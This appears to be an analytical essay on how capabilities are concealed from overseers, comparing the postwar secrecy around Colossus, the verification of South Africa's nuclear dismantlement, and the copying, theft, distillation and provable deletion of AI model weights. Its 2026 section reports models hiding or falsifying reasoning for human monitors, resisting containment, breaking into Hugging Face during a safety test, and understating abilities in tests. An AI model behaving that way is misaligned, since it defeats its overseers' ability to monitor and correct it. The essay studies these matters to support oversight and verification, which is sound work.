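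It was a fairly weak overseer. The prime minister appointed its nine members, received its annual report, and could cut anything that would harm the agencies' work before Parliament saw it. But in the version of the Act that Parliament passed in 1994, the prime minister also had to say whether anything had been cut. This is close to Pozen's remedy for deep secrets, which is to have the keepers disclose in general terms that they are keeping something. (A later Act has replaced that part of the law.)

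The government hid Colossus from the Germans, and then from historians, engineers and the British public. It did not have to hide the machine from an intelligence oversight body, because none existed yet. The oversight committee began work nineteen years after the photographs of Colossus went into the archive. The codebreakers' methods were still classified then, but a technical report from 1945 had little to do with spending, administration or policy, which the committee examined.

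Parliament did have general authority over public money, but GCHQ evaded legislators to get approval for a $700 million spy satellite called Zircon, according to the journalist Duncan Campbell in The Register's *Global spy system ECHELON confirmed at last* (2015). Campbell had made a BBC programme about the satellite, and police searched his home and office in February 1987. If his account is right, Zircon is a closer precedent than Colossus for hiding something from overseers, because the legislators had a claim to know. But the secrecy was much less successful, since Zircon was exposed before it was ready to launch.

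A serious reply is that Britain may have had no overseer for GCHQ partly because so few people knew there was anything to oversee. Pozen draws a similar point from the political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, who argued in 1996 that citizens can at least challenge the keepers of a shallow secret but are entirely at the mercy of those who keep a deep one.

Aldrich's account of the Special Operations Executive (SOE), Britain's wartime sabotage organisation, provides some evidence for this. SOE's existence was no secret after spring 1945, and memoirs and books about captured agents soon began to reveal its failures. In 1958 the MP Irene Ward led a campaign in Parliament for an inquiry. Harold Macmillan, who disliked any disclosure about secret services, reluctantly agreed to some form of inquiry, and in 1966 the government published an official history of SOE in France. There was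 no comparable campaign about Bletchley Park, although it had employed thousands of people and mattered at least as much to the war.

However, the pressure over SOE led to a book but no permanent committee. After *The Ultra Secret* came out in 1974, the public could know that Britain had run a huge codebreaking organisation, but Parliament took another twenty years to create an overseer for its successor. Spy scandals and Labour's suspicion of the secret services had more to do with the overseer's creation than any revelation about the war. The reply is strongest for the years before 1974, when most MPs did not know enough to ask. Secrecy may then have helped prevent the creation of an oversight body, which is easier than deceiving one that already exists and knows what to look for.

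### Concealment and its neighbours

Concealment means knowingly keeping a fact from someone entitled to it. The German army was not entitled to know about Colossus, so keeping it from them was not concealment. Whether the British public was entitled to know after the war is harder to say. Pozen thinks citizens of a democracy can claim a right to information about what their government does in their name, even when it does not concern them personally. On that view, the postwar secrecy was concealment from the public, perhaps with a good excuse. It was not concealment if entitlement requires a legal right or an agreed role, such as an oversight body has.

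Three other practices resemble concealment and are often called that. One is withholding access, where the owner admits that a system exists and says what it can do, but won't let others use it. GCHQ would have been withholding access if it had announced Colossus in 1946 and kept everyone away from it. Overseers may object to this, particularly if they need to run their own tests, but they know that the system exists and what its owner says it can do.

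A developer may also not have measured what its model can do. This is common and may be becoming more so. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers have far less time with each model than they used to, and that the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. A developer that first learns of an ability this way had not been concealing it. A model may also understate its ability in tests. In December 2025, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published an evaluation of ten methods for detecting this.

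A harder case is a developer that avoids a test because it would have to report the result. It has no result to hide, but it knows that it skipped the test and why. If it lets an overseer believe that it ran the test and found nothing, it is concealing both facts.

Misreporting means giving a false account, and it counts as concealment only when the person giving it knows it is false. GCHQ's 2024 press release about Colossus gave a false account, but almost certainly by mistake. A company that exaggerates what its model can do is also misreporting, but it misleads its overseers without hiding any ability from them.

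### Two cases from 2026

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is a clear example of withholding access. In April 2026 the company announced the model, cited a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Outsiders knew that the model existed, what Anthropic thought it could do, and what the selected organisations were supposed to use it for, but they could not use it themselves.

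In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether Anthropic was exaggerating. It found that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. That month Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. None of this shows when Anthropic first knew about the hacking ability or how soon it told any official testers, so the public announcement cannot by itself rule out an earlier period of concealment.

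The second case is less clear. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had offered the public. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some people inside and outside the companies wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

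Part of this was already public, as Mills pointed out. A mathematician at Anthropic, working with an unreleased version of Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs, and unreleased models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone following the news knew that such models existed and were very good at mathematics and hacking.

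Other claims rest on the insiders alone. They told Mills that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote out a misleading version of it for human monitors. These sources were close to the work, but many were also arguing for a particular decision inside their companies, and outsiders cannot easily check what they said.

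In the replies that Mills printed, the companies did not deny having the models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

Colossus in 1950 was a deep secret to nearly everyone. The unreleased models in November 2026 were at most a shallow secret, since an overseer who read the news could ask both companies what they had and what it could do. Keeping a model from customers is different from keeping facts about it from a regulator or a testing institute, so Mills's report does not establish concealment. Whether the companies concealed anything from those bodies depends on what they had told them and what they were obliged to tell them.

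Pozen's problem of specification applies here too. The public knew that the two companies had stronger models in reserve, but not how many there were or whether any of them could do something that no published proof or reported break-in had revealed. Such an ability could still be a deep secret, because an overseer who asked a general question about unreleased models might get a truthful answer that didn't mention it.

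## What dismantling a machine conceals

An owner can hide a machine by taking it apart. Dismantling can end a capability, remove the evidence that it existed, or reassure people that it is gone, but achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. A government can break up a machine and keep the people who know how to build another. It can also destroy the evidence so thoroughly that outsiders cannot check its later claim that the machine is gone.

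When Britain broke up most of the Colossi, it removed much of the evidence but gave up much less of the capability. The dismantling reassured nobody, because few people who might have wanted reassurance had ever heard of the machines.

### The capability that survived

Haigh and Priestley found that, besides the two Colossi, Sir Edward Travis, the head of Bletchley Park, kept the four newest Robinsons, the equipment for preparing their tapes, and the research group that worked on them. The Robinson was an earlier and much slower machine that compared two loops of paper tape. Either tape could carry any data, so the Robinson was not tied to one cipher as Colossus was. At the end of the war, the United States turned down the offer of a Colossus but was keen to have a Robinson. British intelligence later hired engineers from the Post Office and from the company that had built the bombes, and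 built four new Robinsons with Colossus-type circuits.

Copeland has argued that Turing, Newman and Flowers would quickly have adapted the Colossi to scientific work if they had been allowed to keep them. Haigh and Priestley call this fanciful. Newman's plan supports their view, because he wanted the surplus machines mainly for their parts.

Haigh and Priestley also locate the capability in the partnership between Bletchley Park and the Post Office research station at Dollis Hill, rather than in the machines. In their account, the Bletchley codebreakers knew exactly what needed counting, and the Dollis Hill engineers were used to building telephone equipment that ran unattended day and night.

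They compare this with American projects that had only part of the combination. In mid-1942 an engineer working for the US Army's codebreakers began a machine called Freak, which used fast electronic counters and paper tape, much as Colossus later did. The army abandoned it two years later because neither the counters nor the memory ever worked reliably. Bell Labs, the American counterpart of Dollis Hill, did have the engineers. It built a million-dollar machine for attacking Enigma, but the machine achieved little because Britain refused to share its methods while Bell Labs was designing it.

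A few failures don't prove a theory about institutions, but the speed of the work at Dollis Hill also supports it. Haigh and Priestley estimate that the detailed design and construction of the first Colossus took only about four months, because the engineers had already developed three of its four main subsystems for the Robinsons. Those engineers could probably have built another Colossus even after the machines were dismantled.

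The capability could still fade. After the war, the engineer Allen Coombs proposed building a finished circuit without a mock-up, as his team had done in wartime, but he "was quickly disabused" of the idea.

### Parts, papers and a rebuilt Colossus

Much of Colossus was standard telephone-exchange equipment, and a visitor who saw a rack of it in a Post Office store would have learned very little. The circuits that matched the German cipher wheels were the revealing part. Newman had practical reasons for his disposal plan, but it saved the parts that revealed little and broke up the ones that identified the target. Some parts went to Newman's computing laboratory at Manchester after signs of their purpose had been removed.

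Papers were harder to control. In *The Colossus Rebuild Project*, Sale describes starting work in 1993 with eight wartime photographs and some fragments of circuit diagrams that engineers had kept "quite illegally". His first job was to draw the machine's frame accurately from the photographs. This took three months, according to a short online history from Stanford University, also titled *The Colossus Rebuild Project*. None of the photographs clearly showed the tape reader, so Sale's team found Arnold Lynch, who had designed it in 1942, and he explained how it worked.

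In June 1994 Sale visited Coombs, who gave him all his wartime notes, including some circuit diagrams. Sale wrote that this gift "really made the rebuild possible". Parts were easier to find because telephone companies were scrapping their old exchanges for digital ones. Hundreds of people searched their garages and lofts for valves.

By early 1996 the team had a basic machine that worked on two of the five rows of signals. But they lacked a proper account of how the codebreakers had used Colossus until late 1996, when Sale obtained a copy of a detailed description of the attack on Tunny by Albert Small, an American who had been posted to Bletchley Park. The National Security Agency had put the description in the US National Archives with thousands of other wartime documents.

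The gaps in the record still delayed the rebuild. In 2000 Sale had to guess which logic circuits belonged to which switches on a large control panel, and he got it wrong. The team discovered the mistake in March 2002, after a volunteer had wired the whole panel, and rewiring it took him nearly six months. In May 2004 the machine found the starting positions of all five chi wheels for a German text that the team had enciphered again using wartime wheel patterns. Crypto Museum dates the project's completion to November 2007.

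In *The Colossus Rebuild Project in detail*, Sale put the work at more than 6,000 days of volunteer effort over ten years, or roughly 27 years for one person working full time. In ITPro's *Q&A* he called it "reverse engineering, squared". Comparing this with Dollis Hill's four months gives some idea of how much harder the job became once the drawings had gone and the original team had broken up, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because Sale's volunteers had little money and no laboratory.

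The rebuild shows that Britain did not destroy all the evidence, but it would not have helped an overseer in 1950. Sale could talk to the engineers because the government had already admitted that Colossus existed. A working replica also can't show how many originals there were, and an inspector needs that kind of count to decide whether a capability is gone.

### South Africa's secret bombs

The closest case in which outsiders had to make that judgement is South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. VERTIC (2021), which studies treaty verification, describes the work there as the only practical experience of trying to verify how much nuclear material an enrichment programme had made outside international safeguards.

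South Africa completed six nuclear devices and made the uranium core of a seventh. They were gun-type weapons, which explode when a propellant fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope these weapons need, and an enrichment plant raises that share. South Africa's first device used uranium enriched to about 80 per cent.

President F. W. de Klerk took office in 1989 and soon decided to give up South Africa's nuclear weapons. The dates below come mainly from *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material only for the purposes they have declared.

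| Date | What South Africa did |
|---|---|
| February 1990 | Closed the plant that made highly enriched uranium, and ordered the devices dismantled |
| 10 July 1991 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 6 September 1991 | Finished returning the weapons uranium to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation |
| 16 September 1991 | Signed the agreement that admitted inspectors |
| 17–23 March 1993 | Destroyed most of the programme's secret documents |
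| 24 March 1993 | Announced that the programme had existed |

The documents therefore went in the last week before the announcement, when inspectors had been visiting the country for sixteen months.

Accounts differ on how completely South Africa had dismantled the devices by 1991. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee in charge, said that the work was essentially complete by the end of June that year. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, says that the devices were stored without their uranium until 1993 in case the government wanted to restart the programme. Kelley was a weapons engineer on the inspection team and the only IAEA employee cleared to examine the designs. The IAEA reported only that the sensitive components were destroyed or unusable by 23 March 1993, which fits either account. If Kelley is right, South Africa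 still had six bombs, complete except for their uranium, when it joined the treaty.

### What the inspectors saw in 1992

Most analysts had assumed since the 1980s that South Africa had a weapons programme, and in October 1991 it declared a stock of highly enriched uranium that Kelley puts at hundreds of kilograms. But the declaration did not mention weapons, as the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* points out, and neither did the inspectors' first report.

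The inspectors had asked to visit Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, where South Africa had dug two deep shafts in the 1970s for a nuclear test. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes a corrugated metal building there, which the team was told was an Air Force store and workshop. The team took samples and found no evidence that nuclear devices had been tested there, which was correct because South Africa had abandoned the test. But Stumpf later wrote that in 1987 South Africa had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of the shafts. This was probably the same building, which would mean the inspectors had walked over one of the shafts they were looking for.

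They also visited Building 5000 at the Pelindaba research centre and were told it had been used for general reactor experiments. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, thinks early weapons manufacture probably took place there.

The team had visited both places and examined the uranium but reported no weapons programme. Its instructions covered material and facilities, and Stumpf argues that South Africa had no duty to reveal a programme it had already ended. Measuring uranium can show how much a country made, but not why.

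### Counting the uranium

Enrichment doesn't create or destroy uranium-235. The plant takes in natural uranium, the feed, and separates it into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of depleted uranium, called tails. All the uranium-235 in the feed has to end up in one or the other, apart from losses inside the plant. If F, P and T are the weights of feed, product and tails, and x is the share of uranium-235 in the product, then with South Africa's figures:

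F = P + T

0.00711F = xP + 0.00456T

Each tonne of tails had therefore lost about 2.55 kilograms of uranium-235. Cochran used a figure of 370,643 kilograms for the tails, which gives a total loss of about 945 kilograms. Some of the tails came from starting up the plant or making reactor fuel. After allowing for those, Cochran calculated that about 752 kilograms had gone into highly enriched uranium.

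This calculation depends on measurements of the tails, which were poor. Depleted uranium was worth little, so the plant's managers had not weighed or analysed it carefully. Operators had filled hundreds of cylinders with it (Stumpf says more than 270, Cochran about 600), in layers of varying composition. The tails held more than twice as much uranium-235 as the enriched product, so a small error in measuring them could hide a lot of bomb material.

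South Africa gave the uncertainty in the average tails figure as 0.00071. Multiplying that by the weight of the tails gives 263 kilograms of uranium-235. The usual margin is twice that, or 526 kilograms, which South Africa also published. (Cochran's summary gives 256 kilograms, but this seems to be roughly half what his own numbers imply.) By Cochran's estimate of the material each weapon needed, 526 kilograms would make about nine gun-type bombs. The balance on its own could not have ruled out a hidden arsenal larger than the declared one.

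South Africa said the margin was more than five times the actual gap between the calculated and declared amounts. From this, Cochran inferred a gap of 88 to 105 kilograms, which is still enough for one or two bombs.

The inspectors narrowed the gap by going through the plant's records. South Africa at first offered only the operating records of the pilot plant, which had made all the highly enriched uranium. The team said this was not enough and then received the accounts of the second enrichment plant, details of imported uranium, and figures for the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980. The safeguards agreement required a country to keep such records for only five years, but South Africa still had many from as far back as the mid-1970s. The team examined thousands of them, concentrating on periods when production had changed, and analysed samples of the uranium.

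The records also allowed a check on whether the plant could have made more highly enriched uranium than South Africa declared. A chemical accident shut it down in August 1979, and operators withdrew no more of the material until July 1981. For six months in 1986 the plant made power-station fuel instead. By Cochran's count, it produced highly enriched uranium for about 115 months of its fifteen-year working life. Making enough for another bomb would have taken more running time, which someone would have had to hide consistently in the production logs, transfer records and electricity figures.

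In September 1993 the IAEA reported that explanations from South African staff and a closer look at the records had substantially reduced the discrepancy. The agency thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount was consistent with both the feed and what the plant could have produced. A separate discrepancy at the second plant, which made low-enriched uranium, was still unexplained.

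### Checking the weapons

After the announcement in March 1993, the inspectors also had to check what had happened to the bombs. They compared records of the uranium sent to Armscor, the state arms manufacturer that built most of the devices, with records of the uranium returned, and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium had come back.

For the other parts, the inspectors relied on logbooks that recorded how each device was built. According to Kelley, South Africa had kept these as proof for outsiders. They compared the logbooks with handwritten dismantling lists and the identification numbers on surviving components, and the numbers matched. But South Africa had kept no record of dismantling the experimental models or the first device, which it had built for a demonstration test. Nor had anyone recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the weapons programme received.

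The team interviewed staff and visited the factories, vaults and test ranges, along with an abandoned coal mine where the first device had been stored. South Africa did not allow questions about foreign suppliers or about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the weapons. Kelley found South Africa's cooperation exceptional within those limits.

At an explosives range near Potchefstroom, the team picked up a piece of shrapnel from a test that was not supposed to have involved enriched uranium, but laboratory analysis found traces of it. The inspectors asked about the test without revealing what they had found, and the South Africans said they had machined the metal parts on the same lathes as the bomb cores. Kelley considered this an adequate explanation. The questioning was also a useful test of South African honesty, because the people answering did not know what they needed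 to explain.

Inspectors watched in July 1993 as workers filled the Vastrap shafts with sand and concrete plugs. According to South African History Online, the IAEA confirmed in August 1994 that South Africa had dismantled its six weapons and the unfinished seventh. Inspectors revisited the main sites in 2004, and in 2010 the agency concluded that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

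South Africa never published the size of its stock, and outside estimates vary widely. Cochran estimated that it had produced the equivalent of about 735 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, while the Carnegie Endowment (2004) put the stock at about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and 55 kilograms enriched to 80 per cent. The two figures measure different things, and South Africa had planned to start diluting some of its material in 1992, but it is unclear whether these two factors explain the whole difference.

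### Why the check was possible

Destroying what remains of a capability can help end it but make it harder to prove that it has ended. In 1993 the inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining drawings and components that could help someone build a bomb. They wanted the archive records kept for three more months, in case of further questions, and then destroyed too. This was a sensible way to prevent another programme, but it left later investigators with less to examine.

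The IAEA then lost most of its own evidence. Kelley writes that by 2004 almost none of the team's detailed notes and photographs could be found. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year. Anyone checking the verdict now depends heavily on the published reports and the memories of people who were there.

South Africa also had chemical and biological weapons programmes, but only the nuclear dismantling received international verification, according to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*. The nuclear treaty came with an established inspectorate and the biological weapons treaty had none, so the lack of verification doesn't prove that the other programmes were impossible to check. But a biological programme would have been harder to audit even with inspectors, because someone can grow a new stock of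 bacteria from a small sample.

The inspectors in South Africa could reconstruct fifteen years of secret work, with some uncertainty, because they had a large, measurable amount of uranium to account for and a government that wanted them to succeed. Colossus contained no comparable material to trace. Its valves and relays were ordinary stock, and once engineers had reused them, no shortage would have revealed that ten machines had existed or that two were still running. An AI model's weights are even harder to account for, because deleting one copy doesn't show whether others remain. An inspector would therefore have to start from the chips and electricity used to train the model.

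## Copying and deleting software

Britain had one machine fewer each time it dismantled a Colossus, but a company that deletes an AI model may still have another copy, because the weights are files. Easy copying also makes a model harder to keep secret, since a thief or a careless employee can copy the files too.

### How long a copy takes

The size of the files depends on how many parameters the model has (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and how much space each one takes. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary desktop hard drive. A byte is eight bits, and a one-gigabit internet connection, which many homes now have, carries a billion bits a second. The time needed to send a copy is therefore:

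8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

Some real models are larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model would take 6.2 hours to send over the same connection, or 37 minutes over one ten times as fast.

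Tony Sale's volunteers needed nearly fifteen years to rebuild one Colossus, mostly without the original drawings, so Dollis Hill's work on the first machine is a fairer comparison. Haigh and Priestley estimate that its detailed design and construction took about four months, on top of earlier work on its main parts. Four months is about 2,900 hours, more than a thousand times the time needed to copy the one-terabyte model. A computer can also check automatically that a copy matches the original.

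### What the copy needs

Unlike a Colossus, which was a complete machine, a file of weights does nothing until someone loads it into suitable chips. Nvidia's B300, a current data-centre chip, has 288 gigabytes of fast memory. Four could hold a one-terabyte model but would leave little memory for running it, so a typical server with eight is a more realistic minimum. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) put the cost of using a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November 2026. At that price, eight chips cost about $500,000 a year.

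A small company could afford that. But a developer that wanted to run large teams of AI agents on a thousand such servers would need 8,000 chips and about $500 million a year. A computing site of that size is much harder to hide than a hard drive containing the model.

The copy also needs software that divides the calculation among the chips. The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights for anyone to download, it also supplied infrastructure for running the model. A thief who took only the weights of a secret model might have to write some of that software.

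Skilled staff are harder to copy than machines or model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge used to improve AI systems. This knowledge is spread across source code, documents, conversations, experiments and people's heads. Someone who steals the weights gets a finished model but, like someone who had stolen a Colossus, may not know how to build a better one. This limits how long a stolen copy stays valuable, because the owner can keep improving the original.

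### Deleting the visible copy

Inspectors in South Africa could look for missing uranium because removing any from a stockpile leaves a shortfall. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a developer could delete a model in front of an inspector and still have a copy in another building.

The developer also has a strong motive to keep a copy. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. A disk that can hold the model costs very little. A developer that deletes its model gives up that investment but has no good way to prove the deletion, so an overseer who knows this has little reason to be reassured, even if the deletion is honest.

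Honest developers may not know where all the copies of their models are. They save many intermediate versions during training, make back-ups, and load the finished weights onto servers in several places. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that many people have access to a large language model's weights because so many teams work on it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, though this would probably become less common. A company could announce in good faith that it had deleted a model when copies still existed. That would be misreporting, but it would become concealment if the company later found a copy and did not correct the statement.

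### Theft and leaks

Extra copies protect an owner against losing a model but make it harder to keep secret. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others. A single copy then has a 95 per cent chance (0.99⁵) of staying secret for five years. With twenty copies, the chance that none leaks falls to about 37 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and real copies are not independent, because one dishonest administrator may be able to reach all of them. But the risk rises with the number of copies and the number of people who can open them.

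In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked them online for anyone to download. Meta could not recall them. The models' existence was already public, but the leak showed how quickly an owner can lose control of a file.

Deliberate theft seems to be rarer, or at least less visible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none had occurred, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a company that notices a theft may not disclose it.

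In a closer case, Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a news article from Taiwan, reports that the company first said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models. After a second intrusion on 24 October, it disclosed in November that intruders had accessed incomplete model weights belonging to some customers. The first statement may have been accurate when the company made it, but a customer who relied on it in late October would have been wrong about who could access its model.

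A foreign intelligence service could steal a hidden model without an oversight body learning that the model exists, because the service would have good reason to keep the theft quiet. John Cairncross passed Tunny decrypts to Moscow in 1943, but the British public learned nothing about the cipher for more than thirty years. A public leak would be much more informative, because anyone with enough chips could then test the model.

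### Protecting the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was the main early study of how to prevent such thefts. It sets out five security levels, based on the kind of attacker a developer's defences should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
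| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and dishonest insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of those states |

Later work has mostly tried to turn the upper levels into practical requirements. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper recommends several layers of defence, including encrypted processing and a dedicated team that continuously monitors who has access to what. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, sets requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand a top-priority attack by a leading state.

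Actual protection is probably well below that in many places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that some developers had promised to secure their weights against crime groups and insiders, roughly level 3, while others had made no public commitment. It also warned that some important measures, such as securing the hardware supply, would probably take years. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't close the gap, even though companies have strong reasons to protect their property.

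The know-how behind a model is even harder to protect than its weights. A company can gather the weights in one place and guard them, but RAND warns in its 2026 report that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can give away some technical insights.

Better security can both help and hinder oversight. A developer that keeps only a few closely guarded copies of a model can give an inspector a reliable list of them, which it couldn't do if copies were on dozens of laptops. But it can also hide the model from overseers more easily, because fewer employees will come across it. Preventing theft doesn't require secrecy from regulators, since a developer can describe a model's capabilities to an oversight body without handing over the weights.

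### Distillation

A model's abilities can also spread without anyone copying its weights. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a capable model, the teacher, and saves the answers. The developer then trains another model, the student, to produce similar answers. The student has its own weights and may be much smaller.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a modest example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and produced 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

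People can copy some of an AI model's ability from its answers, particularly when the answers include the reasoning. Colossus did not have this weakness, because no number of Tunny decrypts would have shown anyone how to build the machine.

Companies often distil their own models. Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, cited Google's Gemini Flash models, which are smaller, faster versions of larger Gemini models. Deleting a model therefore does not delete what its distilled versions learned from it. If a developer says it has destroyed a dangerous model, the overseer also needs to ask which other models it trained on that model's answers.

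In 2026 distillation became a dispute between the United States and China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mainly Chinese groups of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but said the groups could not reproduce the models' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

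The release of Kimi K3 in July intensified the argument. American officials threatened an investigation and sanctions, and China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The point about timing is not very strong, because a developer can start collecting a rival model's answers as soon as it goes on sale.

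On 8 September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how those companies build models. They said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers worldwide. At the end of the month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

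Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, has the most detailed public figures. The company said it had stopped campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February, and gave these counts for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
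| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

Anthropic competes with these companies, but it can see its own traffic, so its counts are better evidence than its claims about what the developers gained. The totals also include exchanges in which Claude did other jobs, such as the many that Zhipu used to clean up answers it had already collected.

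It is less clear how much student models gain from distillation. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

Z.ai's experience supports parts of both accounts. Its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed a planned November release partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to one of The Business Times' anonymous sources. But Z.ai released GLM-5.4 that month, and said a new design let it match models about three or four times its size. Losing distillation apparently helped delay a major model, though the company could still make progress in other ways.

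Reuters described distillation as a way to preserve selected skills in a smaller system. The smaller system does not inherit the original model's safeguards. Anthropic's research suggests that the gains can also extend beyond the selected skills. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the answers used to train it contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything.

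Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had not offered to the general public. It saw Zhipu try to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest model on general release, then give up and turn to models with weaker safeguards. Preventing this kind of copying is a legitimate reason to delay a release, but not to keep a model from an oversight body, since a few official testers need far fewer than 151 million answers.

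### Proving that a device is empty

Computer scientists have developed a way for a device to prove that it has wiped its memory. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik introduced the software version in 2010 for small embedded devices. The owner of an infected sensor, for example, might want proof that no malicious code remains before installing new software.

In the simplest version of the test, an inspector (the verifier) sends the device a string of random data exactly as large as its writable memory. The device stores the string and sends it back. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines success as the verifier's random data filling all of the device's writable memory at some point during the test.

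The test works because random data cannot be compressed. If the device keeps 100 bits of its old contents, it has no room for 100 bits of the new string and must guess them when it replies. The chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. For a device with one terabyte of memory on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the random data would take 2.2 hours to arrive and another 2.2 hours to return.

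Later researchers reduced the amount of data the verifier has to send. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) describes a 2011 method in which the verifier sends only a short random value, which the device uses in a calculation that should need all its memory.

A device can cheat by keeping its old contents while a second computer stores the random data or does the calculation. Until 2019, all the software methods therefore assumed that nobody else could communicate with the device during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three methods that are secure without complete isolation, as long as communication with the outside helper is relatively slow.

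A successful test shows that one device overwrote its memory during the test, but not whether someone had copied the contents beforehand. If an employee had copied the weights to another disk the day before, the device would still pass, and the employee could load them back the day after. Testing every device on a developer's list would still miss any that the developer had left off. No improvement to the method can fix this, because a device's memory contains no information about copies elsewhere.

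### Accounting for copies

An overseer who wants more than this has to start before anyone deletes anything. It could, for example, have the developer list every place where it keeps the weights, sign a statement that the list is complete, and provide a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single byte. Inspectors could then check each listed copy without taking the model away. The fingerprint would not match an altered version, and the list would not reveal a copy the developer had left out, but the signed statement would make it harder for the developer to claim that it had forgotten one.

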